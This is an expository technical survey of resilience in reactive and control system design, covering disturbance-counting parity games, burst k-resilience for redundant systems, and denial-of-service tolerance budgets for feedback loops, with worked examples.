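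The first risk update then gives rank 1 to three more vertices, $v_3$, $v_4$ and $v_6$. The environment can move the token from $v_3$ to $v_2$ and from $v_6$ to $v_4$. At $v_4$ the agent chooses the move. No disturbance can harm the agent while it stays there, but $v_4$ has colour 1, so it loses if it stays forever. To win, it must eventually move to $v_2$ and risk a disturbance that would send the token to $v_1$.

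The vertex $v_4$ also shows why the earlier method for safety guarantees doesn't work here. In a safety game, the agent only has to avoid danger, so it can keep away from harmful disturbance edges whenever it has a safe alternative. At $v_4$, however, the agent would break the guarantee if it avoided danger forever.

The second disturbance update gives $v_5$ rank 2, because a disturbance edge leads from $v_5$ to $v_3$. Two disturbances are enough to beat the agent from $v_5$. The first moves the token to $v_3$, the environment then moves it to $v_2$, and the second disturbance moves it to $v_1$.

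The ranks do not change after that. No disturbance edge from $v_7$, $v_8$, $v_9$ or $v_{10}$ leads to a ranked vertex, and the agent can win from these four vertices without visiting one. The rigged game separates them into two pairs. From $v_7$ and $v_8$, infinitely many disturbances can keep returning the token to $v_8$, which has colour 1. From $v_9$ and $v_{10}$, neither disturbances nor the environment's moves can take the token out of the pair, and both vertices have colour 0.

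| Vertices | Resilience value | Tolerance number |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0 | None |
| $v_2, v_3, v_4, v_6$ | 1 | 0 |
| $v_5$ | 2 | 1 |
| $v_7, v_8$ | $\omega$ | No finite limit |
| $v_9, v_{10}$ | $\omega+1$ | No limit |

An ordinary solver would report only that the agent wins from nine of the ten vertices, not that a single disturbance can defeat it from four of those nine.

### Why the ranks are correct

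One half of the proof shows that $k$ disturbances can beat any strategy the agent uses from a vertex of rank $k$. If the vertex got its rank from a disturbance update, a disturbance can move the token to a vertex whose rank is one lower. If it got its rank from a risk update, the environment can either violate the guarantee outright or force the token to a vertex whose rank is no higher. Each new vertex got its rank at an earlier update than the last. This can't continue forever, so the run must eventually reach a lost vertex or violate the guarantee outright. The rank falls by one with each disturbance and never rises, so $k$ disturbances are enough.

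The other half shows that the agent can survive $k-1$ disturbances. At a vertex of rank $k$, the agent has an ordinary winning strategy that never visits a vertex of lower rank, because otherwise the risk update would have lowered the first vertex's rank. A disturbance lowers the rank of the agent's position by at most one, because otherwise the disturbance update would have given the original position a lower rank. After each consequential disturbance, the agent ignores the earlier moves and starts the strategy for its new position. After $k-1$ disturbances the rank is still at least 1, so the agent wins if no further disturbance occurs.

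Neider and colleagues also show how to combine these strategies into one. For parity games, the agent's move then depends only on the current vertex, so the most resilient controller needs no more memory than an ordinary winning controller.

The finite values are therefore always smaller than the number of vertices. In a game with ten vertices, the highest possible finite value is 9, which means a tolerance number of 8. If some strategy survives nine disturbances from a vertex, the best strategy from there survives any finite number of them.

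The same procedure can compute the tolerance number of an existing controller. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* evaluates a strategy by removing every action the strategy does not use and analysing what is left. In the ten-vertex game, we could likewise delete the agent's edges that the controller does not use, then run the two updates on the smaller graph.

### Cost and conditions

For a graph with $|V|$ vertices, the algorithm calls an ordinary game solver a number of times proportional to $|V|$. It also solves one rigged game, which has an extra copy of each of the agent's vertices, so the ten-vertex example becomes a rigged game with 15 vertices. For parity games, the total time is quasipolynomial (slightly faster-growing than any polynomial), as it is for the solvers themselves. One run produces the values of all vertices and a strategy that achieves them.

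The method requires every game it solves to be determined, meaning that from each vertex, one side or the other can force a win. It also needs a solver for those games. Both conditions hold for the guarantees designers normally use.

Prefix-independence requires more care. It means that adding or removing a finite stretch at the beginning of a run doesn't change the winner. Parity conditions have this property because they depend only on what happens infinitely often. Many natural guarantees don't have it, and for those the algorithm can return a number that is too high or too low.

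In a two-vertex example from Neider and colleagues, the agent must not visit vertex $v$ more than $k$ times, and only a disturbance can take it there from the other vertex, $v'$. The agent can survive $k$ disturbances from $v'$. But an ordinary solver finds no lost vertex, so the algorithm has nothing to start from and assigns no finite rank. In another example, the agent loses only if the run visits only $v'$. The agent wins any run that starts at $v$, whatever happens later, but the algorithm gives $v$ a value of 1.

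The remedy is to add memory to the graph until the guarantee becomes prefix-independent. In the example with the limit on visits, a counter with $k+1$ settings is enough. The values are then correct, but the controller may be larger than necessary. Here it has $k+1$ memory states, although the agent's only strategy requires no memory.

### Recursion and chance

Some systems have infinitely many positions. For example, a program whose functions call themselves keeps a stack of unfinished calls that has no fixed maximum height. Neider and colleagues later studied pushdown safety games, which model such programs, and suggested counting how many exceptions a program can tolerate while still meeting its specification.

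The two updates may never finish on an infinite graph, because the number of vertices no longer limits the finite values. In one example, a position with $n$ symbols on the stack has the value $n$, so there is no highest finite value. The researchers solve this by proving an upper limit on the starting position's value, if that value is finite, and then searching all the values up to the limit. The limit can be doubly exponential in the size of the program's description, and the whole computation takes triply exponential time. If the stack has only one kind of symbol, and so works as a counter, finding the value is PSPACE-complete, which means it needs only polynomial memory but probably more than polynomial time.

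*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* studies games where moves have random outcomes and the guarantee is a probability, such as reaching the target more than 40% of the time. The opponent can use different numbers of disturbances in different runs. In one small example, a single disturbance per run can't push the probability down to 40%, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. But an opponent who always disturbs the agent at one position, and does so with probability 0.2 at another, breaks the guarantee with an average of 1.1 disturbances per run. The worst-case figure suits a guarantee that must hold even under rare bad luck, while the average is better when disturbances are frequent.

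The choice also affects how much computation is needed. For a simple fixed strategy, the average breaking point of a reachability or safety guarantee takes polynomial time to compute, while the paper's worst-case algorithm needs polynomial space. Finding the strategy with the highest average breaking point is harder because it requires solving a stochastic game. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a set of AI-written manuscripts, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for stochastic games, which may make this faster.

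### Resilience against quality

The most resilient strategy may give worse service than another strategy that also meets the guarantee. Neider and colleagues describe a parity game in which the agent chooses between a vertex with colour 2 and a vertex with colour 0. Either choice meets the guarantee. If larger recurring colours mean better service, the agent gets better service at the vertex with colour 2, but its tolerance number is 0 there and 1 at the vertex with colour 0. The algorithm always chooses the more resilient option, even if that adds little resilience and greatly reduces quality. The researchers leave balancing resilience and quality to later work.

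Strategies with the same resilience value can differ in how often they take risks, because the value doesn't depend on that frequency. At a vertex like $v_4$, an agent with some memory could wait a thousand steps before each risky move. It would still meet the guarantee, since it would keep making the move, and disturbances would have fewer opportunities to occur. With more memory it could wait even longer, so no finite-memory strategy makes the risky moves as rare as possible.

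In another of their games, the agent chooses between two routes, and every vertex has the value $\omega$. On one route, an undesirable event such as an unanswered request happens only after two disturbances in a row. On the other, one disturbance is enough, but disturbances can occur in fewer places. The model doesn't include the frequency of disturbances, so it can't be used to determine which route is better. If disturbances are rare and independent, two in a row will be much rarer than one, and the first route will probably lead to fewer unanswered requests. If they tend to come in pairs, the other route may be better.

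Some lost vertices are better than others, because a disturbance there could move the token back to a vertex from which the agent can win. An agent in a lost position should therefore prefer lost vertices where this can happen. The algorithm, however, gives all lost vertices rank 0 and may choose any of them.

### Where the disturbance edges come from

The main objection to the method is that someone has to supply the disturbance edges. The result is exact for the graph, but if the designer leaves out an edge, the algorithm treats that disturbance as impossible. If the designer adds an edge for a disturbance that could never happen, the result may be too low. A robot on a fine grid may have thousands of positions, and deciding by hand where a slip could take it from each one would be impractical. Neider and colleagues acknowledge that designers need guidance on how to build such models, but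 don't provide any.

*Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) generates the edges automatically from a physical model. Its example is an office robot that fetches coffee and sometimes drives through spilled water. If the robot's designers assume the whole floor is always wet, no controller can guarantee that it will fetch the coffee. If they assume the floor is always dry, the robot may drive so close to a door frame that one skid makes it crash.

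The researchers start from an equation for the robot's motion,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's state, $u_t$ is the control input and $w_t$ is the disturbance. The designer specifies a set of normal disturbances, $W_{\text{normal}}$, and a larger set, $W_{\text{high}}$, that also includes occasional spikes. The software divides the state space into a grid and computes which cells the robot could reach from each cell with each input. It does this once for each set of disturbances. Cells that the robot can reach only under the larger set become the targets of disturbance edges:

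$$\delta^{\text{dist}}(q,u) = \delta^{\text{high}}(q,u) \setminus \delta^{\text{nor}}(q,u).$$

These edges depend on both the cell $q$ and the input $u$, since a skid at full speed leads somewhere different from a skid during a slow turn. In the original games, such edges depend only on the position. Samuel and colleagues therefore add a step between the two updates that removes inputs the controller should no longer consider.

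The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target through either a narrow passage or a wide one. Normal disturbances changed the robot's velocity by up to 0.05 in each direction. An ordinary synthesis tool sent the robot through the narrow passage, which was shorter and, under normal disturbances, just as safe. With spikes of up to 0.5 or 2, the new method sent it through the wide passage.

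| Method | Largest spike | Different resilience values | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synthesis | None | Not computed | 24 minutes |
| Resilient synthesis | 0.5 | 16 | 7 hours 21 minutes |
| Resilient synthesis | 2 | 3 | 49 minutes |

Larger spikes produced fewer values because it took fewer of them to push the robot from the middle of the room into an obstacle. The extra computing time was small with three values but large with sixteen, probably because each additional value requires another round of updates. Neider and colleagues had reported from preliminary experiments that the overhead hardly affected performance, but these results suggest that the effect depends on how many rounds the problem needs.

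This reply answers much of the objection. The designer no longer has to list edges, only to estimate how large a spike can be, for example by measuring how far a robot skids on a wet floor. But a spike outside $W_{\text{high}}$ still has no edge. The number is also no longer exact for the real robot, because the grid overestimates where the robot might go. The controller may therefore be less resilient than the best possible one, although the gap shrinks as the grid becomes finer. If the equation and the two sets are right, the robot still survives at least as many spikes as the calculated number.

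When no equation is available, *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* suggests estimating the model from data by statistical model checking and then applying the same algorithms. Any error in the estimated model carries over to the tolerance number.

An experiment by Samuel and colleagues also shows a weakness of counting disturbances over a whole run. Their robot could meet its guarantee either by entering the left target and staying there or by visiting the right target repeatedly. In an open space, it could do either despite infinitely many spikes. After the researchers added obstacles, every position had a finite value, even those inside the targets, because enough spikes in succession could push the robot into a wall from anywhere. These values don't account for the time the robot might have to return to the middle of the room between spikes.

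## Computing how large a burst can be survived repeatedly

An agent that works for years will eventually exceed any fixed total of disturbances, however well it recovers from each one. The resilience values that Neider and colleagues compute are totals of this kind, because they count every disturbance until the end of the run. A total can also make a system that never recovers look good. For example, the voting system with $2k+1$ copies that nobody repairs survives $k$ failures, but it can't survive another $k$ later.

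Huang, Peled and colleagues (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for the Maximum Software Resilience against Dense Errors*, measure the largest burst of failures that a system can survive repeatedly. A system is $k$-resilient if it can recover from infinitely many bursts of up to $k$ failures, given a short failure-free interval after each burst. Here $k$ is the number of failures survived in each burst, whereas a $k$-resilient strategy in the work of Neider and colleagues survives $k-1$ disturbances in total.

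### A game that restarts after every burst

The method, first published in 2012, uses a finite set of states $S$, including a subset $F$ of error states. The controller chooses among controlled transitions, but an opponent can override its choice with a failure transition. The guarantee is that the system never enters an error state.

Let $G$ be a set of non-error states, which we can call the good region. The game has two phases:

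1. The system is in $G$, and the controller must be able to keep it there for as long as nothing fails. The opponent can wait as long as it likes before causing a failure.
2. The first failure starts the second phase. The controller must bring the system back to $G$ without entering an error state, and the opponent may cause up to $k-1$ more failures on the way.

Once the system is back in $G$, the burst is over and the opponent may cause $k$ failures again. A controller that can always win the second phase can therefore survive any number of bursts. The $k$-resilient states are the largest set $G$ for which such a controller exists, and the resilience level of a state is the largest $k$ for which it is $k$-resilient.

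### Working backwards from the good region

For a given $G$, the algorithm first finds the states from which the controller can return despite $i$ further failures. It does this with two series of sets, starting from the non-error states $L_0 = S \setminus F$:

$$A_i = G \cup \{s : \text{controlled moves lead from } s \text{ to } G \text{ through states in } L_i\},$$

$$L_{i+1} = \{s \in L_0 : \text{every failure from } s \text{ leads into } A_i\}.$$

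From a state in $A_0$, the controller can return to $G$ if nothing else fails. A failure at a state in $L_1$ is acceptable because it leads into $A_0$. From a state in $A_1$, the controller can return through states in $L_1$ only, so it can cope with one failure anywhere along the route. Each further pair of sets allows one more failure. Every $A_i$ contains $G$, because a system in $G$ has already returned.

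After the first failure of a burst, the opponent has $k-1$ left, so that failure must lead into $A_{k-1}$. The algorithm therefore keeps only the states in $G \cap L_k$. It also removes any state from which the controller could not stay inside the remaining set forever, even without failures.

The controller may have depended on returning to some of the states the algorithm has just removed. The algorithm therefore takes the smaller set as the new $G$ and repeats the whole pass until nothing changes. Because it starts with all non-error states and removes only those that can't belong, it ends with the largest set that meets the conditions, called the greatest fixed point.

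The resulting controller needs no memory. When the current state is in the good region, the controller can make any move that stays there. Otherwise, it finds the largest $i$ below $k$ for which the state is in $A_i$ and follows the corresponding route back.

### Three copies of a memory

A small example shows why one pass isn't enough. Suppose a computer has three copies of its memory, detects every failure and can restore a lost copy from any good one. It has three good copies in state $a$, two in $b$, one in $c$ and none in the error state $e$. A failure destroys one copy. In any step without a failure, the controller can restore one copy, or do nothing if all three are good.

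For $k=2$, the algorithm makes three passes:

| Pass | $G$ at the start | $A_0$ | $A_1$ | States kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a, b, c$ | $a, b, c$ | $a, b, c$ | $a, b$ |
| 2 | $a, b$ | $a, b, c$ | $a, b$ | $a$ |
| 3 | $a$ | $a, b, c$ | $a, b$ | $a$ |

In the first pass, the algorithm accepts a return to any non-error state. It removes only $c$, where a single failure leads to $e$.

In the second pass, a computer in $c$ still has to get back to $b$ or $a$. It can if nothing else fails, so $c$ is in $A_0$. But another failure would destroy the last copy, so $c$ is not in $A_1$. A burst of two failures starting in $b$ could therefore destroy every copy, so the algorithm removes $b$.

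The third pass changes nothing, because from $a$ the computer can lose two copies, restore both and be ready for the next burst. With $k=3$, the algorithm eventually removes $a$ as well, and with $k=1$ it keeps $a$ and $b$. The three states therefore have levels 2, 1 and 0.

If the computer can't restore copies, it can still survive the same total number of failures as before, because an opponent who causes a failure at every step never leaves time for a repair anyway. But no state is even 1-resilient, because the computer can't return to full strength after a failure.

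| State | Total failures survived, with or without repair | Repeatable burst with repair | Repeatable burst without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The level can also understate what a system survives. Suppose the computer loses two copies, then keeps restoring one and losing it again forever. It alternates between $b$ and $c$ and never fails. But a partial recovery does not reduce the count, and since the computer never gets back to $a$, all these losses belong to one burst, and the third already exceeds the limit of two.

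### Repairs that take time

In this example, the controller restores a copy in a single move. Real repairs take longer and, as in the flight computer, occupy processors. If repairs were instantaneous in the model, no processor would ever be busy, and the best strategy would be to repair every fault immediately.

A third kind of transition, the repair transition, represents the completion of a repair. This avoids having to record when each repair will finish, which would greatly increase the number of states. The controller decides when to start a repair, but not when it finishes. At each step, it proposes a set of possible next states, which must include the result of every repair that could finish at that point. The opponent then picks one of these states or causes a failure, and only failures count towards $k$. The opponent can't postpone repairs forever, because if repairs have infinitely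 many opportunities to finish, they must finish infinitely often.

The algorithm needs only a small change. Outside $G$, a state in $L_i$ now belongs to $A_i$ if at least one controlled or repair transition leads into $A_i$ and no repair transition leads outside $A_i$. The first condition lets the controller wait for a repair if it has no useful move. The second is needed because the controller can't stop a repair from finishing.

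This model specifies that repairs finish eventually, but not how many seconds they take. A system could therefore be 3-resilient and still be unsuitable for an environment where bursts arrive every minute.

### Running time

One pass takes time proportional to $k$ and to the size of the model, $|\mathcal{T}|$, which includes its states and transitions. Every pass except the last removes at least one state, so the number of passes is at most about $|S|$, and the whole computation takes time

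$$O(k \cdot |S| \cdot |\mathcal{T}|).$$

Repair transitions do not change this bound. If the controller had to move at every step instead of being allowed to wait, the bound would be larger by a factor of $|S|$.

To find the largest possible $k$, the algorithm tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the initial state is no longer $k$-resilient. It then searches between the last two values by repeatedly halving the interval. If the answer is 12, for instance, it succeeds with 8, fails with 16, and then tries 12, 14 and 13. This works because a system that survives bursts of up to 12 also survives bursts of up to 11. The total time is

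$$O(|S| \cdot |\mathcal{T}| \cdot k_{\max} \log k_{\max}).$$

Huang and colleagues (2016) also show how a model checker can solve the problem. They express $k$-resilience in a slightly extended version of the alternating-time $\mu$-calculus, a logic for describing what each player in a game can force. If the system is $k$-resilient, the model checker can supply evidence that a designer can use to derive an optimal control strategy.

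### Experiments with redundant systems

For the 2012 experiments, the researchers modelled five systems that use redundancy to survive faults. They ran the algorithm on a virtual machine with one processor core and 4 GB of memory. They set $k$ in advance to the highest value that each design should tolerate, rather than searching for the maximum. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Size | $k$ | One pass | All passes |
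|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | 6 processors, 6 memory modules | 2 | 2.89 s | 3.54 s |
| Avionics | 8 processors, 8 memory modules | 3 | 43.8 s | 135 s |
| Voting | 20 replicas | 9 | 5.18 s | 13.8 s |
| Voting | 26 replicas | 12 | 15.2 s | 48.1 s |
| Simplified voting | 250 replicas | 124 | 1.36 s | 307 s |
| Byzantine fault tolerance | 6 replicas | 1 | 0.34 s | 1.05 s |
| Byzantine fault tolerance | 9 replicas | 2 | 13.3 s | 58.5 s |
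| Clock synchronisation | 15 servers | 4 | 13.3 s | 25.1 s |

Although the running time is polynomial in the number of states, that number can grow exponentially with the number of components. Adding two processors and two memory modules made the avionics computation 38 times slower and increased its memory use from 516 MB to 2.4 GB. This is still manageable for most hardware, which usually has fewer than ten copies of a component.

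The voting models could be much larger because their replicas are interchangeable. If each replica is either working or faulty, 250 replicas have $2^{250}$ possible combinations, but a model that records only how many are faulty needs 251 states. This shortcut did not work for Byzantine fault tolerance or clock synchronisation, because each component keeps its own record of what it has heard from the others.

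The researchers found that repeating the pass usually added little to the running time. This held for the smaller avionics model, but in the simplified voting model with 250 replicas, the full computation took more than 200 times as long as one pass.

### Why a half and why a third

In the three-copy example, the computer detects every failure, so one good copy is enough. If a client can't tell which replicas are faulty, it has to compare their answers and trust the majority. The correct answer is certain to win only if fewer than half of the replicas are faulty:

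$$n \geq 2k+1.$$

With 20 replicas, that allows nine faults, which is the value used in the experiment.

The limit is lower for Byzantine faults, in which a component may behave arbitrarily, such as by sending different answers to different recipients. The experiment's model is based on Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, an algorithm by Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov that lets replicas agree over a network despite such faults, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty.

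The reason is that a missing answer is ambiguous. If up to $k$ of the $n$ replicas may be faulty, a healthy replica can't wait for more than $n-k$ answers, because the faulty ones may never reply. But the $k$ missing answers might come from healthy replicas that are merely slow, in which case up to $k$ of the answers received are false. That leaves $n-2k$ true answers, which must outnumber the false ones:

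$$n - 2k > k, \quad\text{so}\quad n \geq 3k+1.$$

Nine replicas can therefore tolerate two Byzantine faults, compared with four wrong votes under a simple majority. The clock synchronisation model can also tolerate up to about a third of its clocks drifting too far from the median.

These limits apply to the number of replicas that are faulty at the same time. A system can survive that many faults in every burst if it repairs the replicas, but only once if it doesn't. Either way, adding replicas helps only if they fail independently. If all nine run the same program, an input that crashes it causes nine faults at once.

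### Bursts of broken assumptions

Failed components are easy to count in a system made of replicas, but a robot's designers may have only a written list of assumptions about its environment. Bloem and colleagues describe how Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu used GR(1) specifications to adapt $k$-resilience to this case in 2014.

A GR(1) specification divides both the assumptions and the guarantees into three kinds, as Ehlers and Raman explain:

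- Initial conditions describe the start of a run. For example, the robot starts away from the obstacle.
- Safety conditions restrict each step and the one after it. For example, the robot's x coordinate always changes as the controller requested.
- Liveness conditions require something to happen again and again. For example, the robot keeps switching on its "ready" signal.

Designers can express some other conditions by adding variables. For example, to require that the robot eventually answers every call, they can add a variable that is true while a call is waiting and require it to be false infinitely often. With these restrictions, synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states, although each new yes-or-no variable can double that number.

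Ehlers and Topcu count violations of safety assumptions, since these happen at identifiable moments. An agent is $k$-resilient in their sense if it meets its guarantees whenever at most $k$ violations occur between consecutive violation-free periods that are long enough for it to recover. To find such an agent, they modify the specification so that an ordinary GR(1) synthesis procedure can solve the problem.

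Ehlers and Topcu also found that an agent may have to give up tolerance for violations of one assumption to tolerate violations of another. Suppose, for example, that a robot can patrol either of two corridors, each one cell wide. In the corridor that runs along the x axis, an unexpected move in the x direction is harmless, but one in the y direction sends the robot into a wall. In the other corridor, the reverse is true. The designer can't use a single value of $k$ to decide which corridor is better. Ehlers and Topcu's method therefore lists every Pareto-optimal choice, meaning every choice that can't be improved for one assumption without making it worse for another.

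Their definition leaves the length of the recovery period open. Wakankar and colleagues tested the $(k,b)$ version, in which the designer sets its minimum length to $b$ steps, on the arbiter with four clients and a three-step deadline described earlier. For $k=2$ and $b=3$, their tool built a controller with 39 states in 0.09 seconds. A controller that had to tolerate only a fixed total of violations, with the same $k$, had 29 states and took 0.06 seconds. In this small case, then, repeated tolerance required only ten more states. (The paper describes $k$ as the largest number of violations allowed, but its printed formulas allow only $k-1$, so each controller may be guaranteed to tolerate one violation and not two.)

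### How the two definitions differ

Huang and colleagues count failures, while Ehlers and Topcu count the steps at which an assumption is false. A processor that stays broken for ten steps can therefore be one surprise by the first count and ten by the second, so an agent that is 3-resilient by the first count may not be by the second.

The definitions also require different information from the designer. Huang and colleagues' definition requires a model that includes every failure transition. A GR(1) specification doesn't need one, because when an assumption is violated, the environment may do anything that the remaining assumptions permit. This saves work, but it can include events that would never happen, such as a wheel slip that carries the delivery robot across the whole grid, unless another assumption rules them out.

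The GR(1) version guarantees liveness as well as safety. A controller built by the method of Huang and colleagues, which guarantees only safety, might keep a robot away from the obstacle through every burst but never deliver anything.

### Preparing for a burst before it happens

A $k$-resilient agent has to behave differently even when nothing is going wrong. The delivery robot must keep enough distance from the obstacle before its wheels slip, because it may be too late afterwards. Bloem and colleagues contrast this with adding recovery moves to a finished controller wherever possible. Those moves can rescue the robot if it slips where recovery is possible, but the original controller may still have steered it along the edge of the obstacle.

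Another approach, by Topcu and colleagues, is to weaken the safety assumptions as far as possible before synthesis, so that the agent can tolerate any number of the newly permitted events. Where this works, it is better than $k$-resilience, but it can't help with an event that is harmless once and fatal three times in a row. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), which deals with components that correct another system's outputs, limits the length of the recovery period instead of the size of the burst.

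Bloem and colleagues point out that none of the methods for tolerating violations of GR(1) assumptions helps an agent do as well as possible once the violations exceed what the method covers. A 2-resilient arbiter may therefore stop granting requests after a third violation in the same burst.

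## Deriving a disturbance budget for a control loop

The algorithms for finite models need a list of every state, but a drone's tilt and a tank's pressure vary continuously. Disturbances to these systems also tend to have a duration or size, which a count doesn't measure. Control engineers therefore derive a disturbance budget, a cap on total disturbance under which they can prove the guarantee holds.

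### A loop that loses contact

A feedback loop repeatedly measures a system, compares the measurement with a target and corrects the difference. Someone balancing a broom upright on one palm does this by watching the broom and moving their hand. If they close their eyes, the broom soon falls because it is unstable without correction.

Engineers describe such a system by a list of numbers $x$, its state, measured so that the target is zero. In the simplest models the state changes at the rate

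$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad u = Kx.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes on its own, $B$ describes the effect of the control input $u$, and $K$ is the controller's rule for choosing $u$. The loop is exponentially stable if there are positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ such that

$$\|x(t)\| \le \alpha e^{-\beta t}\|x(0)\|,$$

where $\|x\|$ is the size of the state. The state may grow for a while, by a factor of at most $\alpha$, but in the long run it shrinks towards the target at rate $\beta$ or faster.

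De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, work out how much lost communication such a loop survives. An attacker sometimes jams the network, so that the controller receives no measurements and the actuator (the motor or valve that acts on the system) receives no commands. During an outage, the actuator keeps applying the last command it received. The researchers assume nothing about the attacker's timing. They only limit the total outage time up to time $t$, written $|\Xi(t)|$:

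$$|\Xi(t)| \le \kappa + \frac{t}{\tau}.$$

Here $1/\tau$ is the share of time that outages may take up in the long run, and $\kappa$ is a fixed extra allowance that permits outages at the very start. With $\tau = 10$ and $\kappa = 2$, outages may take up at most 12 of the first 100 seconds.

When the network works, the controller updates often enough to keep the error $e$, the difference between the last measurement it received and the current state, within $\|e\| \le \sigma\|x\|$. The designer chooses $\sigma$, and a smaller value means more messages. The loop then stays exponentially stable if

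$$\tau > \frac{\lambda + \rho_*}{\lambda - \sigma\mu\|BK\|}.$$

With perfect, continuous contact, the state's size at time $t$ is at most $\mu e^{-\lambda t}$ times its starting size. The norm $\|BK\|$ measures how strongly the loop reacts to a measurement error. The product $\sigma\mu\|BK\|$ is therefore the decay rate lost because measurements are always slightly out of date, and it must be smaller than $\lambda$.

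The last constant, $\rho_*$, covers growth during outages. To find it, take constants $\theta$ and $\rho$ such that the uncontrolled system grows by a factor of at most $\theta e^{\rho t}$. Then raise $\rho$, if necessary, until it also covers the effect of the frozen command:

$$\mu\|BK\|\left(1 + \sigma + \theta + \frac{\theta(1+\sigma)\|BK\|}{\rho}\right) \le \lambda + \rho.$$

The smallest such value is $\rho_*$. The proof combines decay and growth in one inequality:

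$$\|x(t)\| \le \mu\|x(0)\|\, e^{-(\lambda - \sigma\mu\|BK\|)\,t \,+\, (\lambda+\rho_*)\,|\Xi(t)|}.$$

The first term in the exponent accounts for decay over the whole run, and the second offsets it in proportion to the total outage time. After we substitute $\kappa + t/\tau$ for $|\Xi(t)|$, the decay term outgrows the outage term exactly when $\tau$ meets the condition above. The allowance $\kappa$ only multiplies the bound by a constant, $e^{\kappa(\lambda+\rho_*)}$. A large $\kappa$ therefore never destroys stability, but it may let the state move far from the target first, which matters if there is an obstacle nearby.

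### The budget for a one-variable loop

Suppose the system $\dot{x} = x + u$ has the controller $u = -2x$. Without control, the state grows like $e^t$. If the controller always has the current state, $\dot{x} = -x$, so the state shrinks like $e^{-t}$. This gives $\lambda = \mu = \theta = 1$ and $\|BK\| = 2$, and the search for $\rho_*$ starts at 1. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the decay rate remaining after accounting for old measurements is $1 - 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$.

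The condition on $\rho$ becomes

$$2\left(2.25 + \frac{2.5}{\rho}\right) \le 1 + \rho, \quad\text{or}\quad \rho^2 - 3.5\rho - 5 \ge 0,$$

so $\rho_* \approx 4.59$. The theorem then requires $\tau > 5.59/0.5 \approx 11.2$, which is a guaranteed budget of about 9% of the time.

For a loop this simple, we can also calculate directly what happens in an outage. Suppose it begins when the state is 1 and the last measurement was also 1. The command stays frozen at $-2$, so $\dot{x} = x - 2$ and

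$$x(t) = 2 - e^{t}.$$

The old command is still useful at first. The state falls, passes through zero after about 0.7 time units, and exceeds its starting size, with the opposite sign, only after $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ time units. An outage of one time unit therefore shrinks the state to 72% of its starting size, although the inequality in the proof allows it to grow more than 160-fold.

The loop can therefore survive some patterns of outages that take up far more than 9% of the time. If outages of 0.9 time units alternate with contact periods of 0.1, communication is down 90% of the time, yet the state still shrinks to 72% of its size in every cycle. This example overstates the loop's general tolerance, though, because the budget has to cover every pattern, including the worst.

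A fairer comparison keeps the proof's decay rate of 0.5 and replaces only its estimate of growth. If the last measurement may be off by up to 25%, an outage of length $L$ multiplies the state's size by at most 1 or $1.5e^{L} - 2.5$, whichever is larger. Neither exceeds $e^{1.11L}$. The stability condition becomes $1.11/\tau < 0.5(1 - 1/\tau)$, so any $\tau$ above about 3.2 is enough, and the budget rises to 31%. The loop fails, however, when outages of 3 time units are separated by 2.2 units of contact. These outages take up 58% of the time, and the state grows by about a quarter in each cycle. The largest share of outage time that the loop tolerates under every pattern is therefore between 31% and 58%, several times what the theorem guarantees.

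Most of the loss comes from one step of the proof. The harm done during an outage depends on the difference between the last measurement and the current state. The proof bounds the size of this difference by the size of the measurement plus the size of the state, which is never too small but can be far too large. At the start of an outage in our example, the difference is at most 0.25 times the state, while the sum can be 2.25 times the state. A second proof in the same paper, based on an energy-like function, gives a budget of 10% for this loop, which is hardly any better.

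A proved budget can thus be far below the true tolerance. If outages reach 12%, the operator loses the guarantee but has no reason to think the loop is about to fail. Proved budgets are also a poor way to rank controllers, since one controller may have a smaller budget only because the proof suits it less well.

De Persis and Tesi say a designer can choose $K$ so that the loop tolerates any share of outage time below 100%, though with larger overshoots and more messages. Their formula doesn't give this result for the one-variable system, because a more aggressive $K$ raises $\rho_*$ along with $\lambda$. The required $\tau$ never falls below about 2.6, so the budget never exceeds about 38%.

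*On Resilient Control of Nonlinear Systems under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2014) shows that the same trade between decay and growth works for some nonlinear systems. If an energy-like function decays at rate $\omega_1$ with contact and grows at rate $\omega_2$ without it, the condition is $\tau > (\omega_1+\omega_2)/\omega_1$. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its proof gives this version.) The result also assumes that the state grows at most exponentially during an outage. The system $\dot{x} = x^2$ breaks this assumption. Starting from 1, it reaches infinity after one time unit, so no budget that allows an outage of that length could protect it.

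### How often outages may begin

So far we have assumed that a message gets through the instant an outage ends. A real network retries at intervals, so each outage can block messages for up to one extra interval $\Delta_*$ after it ends. If the shortest outage lasts $\tau_*$, the required $\tau$ rises by a factor of $1 + \Delta_*/\tau_*$. With both equal to 0.1 in the one-variable loop, $\tau$ must exceed 22.4 and the budget halves to about 4.5%. For the same total outage time, many short outages can block more messages than a few long ones.

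An attacker can take this to the extreme by jamming the network for a moment at each scheduled transmission. The total outage time is then almost zero, but no message ever arrives. For this reason, De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, limit how often outages occur as well as how long they last. Feng and Tesi (2017), in *Networked Systems under Denial-of-Service*, write the limit on the number of outages that begin between times $s$ and $t$ as

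$$n(s,t) \le \eta + \frac{t-s}{\tau_D},$$

where $\tau_D$ is the average spacing between the starts of outages and $\eta$ allows for a few in quick succession. Outage time has a similar limit, $\kappa + (t-s)/T$.

Both limits apply from any starting time $s$. If they applied only from time zero, a quiet period would allow a longer outage later. With $\tau = 11.2$, a thousand quiet seconds would permit a single outage of nearly a hundred seconds. In the ideal model this would be harmless, because the state would have shrunk to almost zero before the outage began. In practice, small disturbances keep the state away from zero, and an unstable system would magnify them enormously during such an outage.

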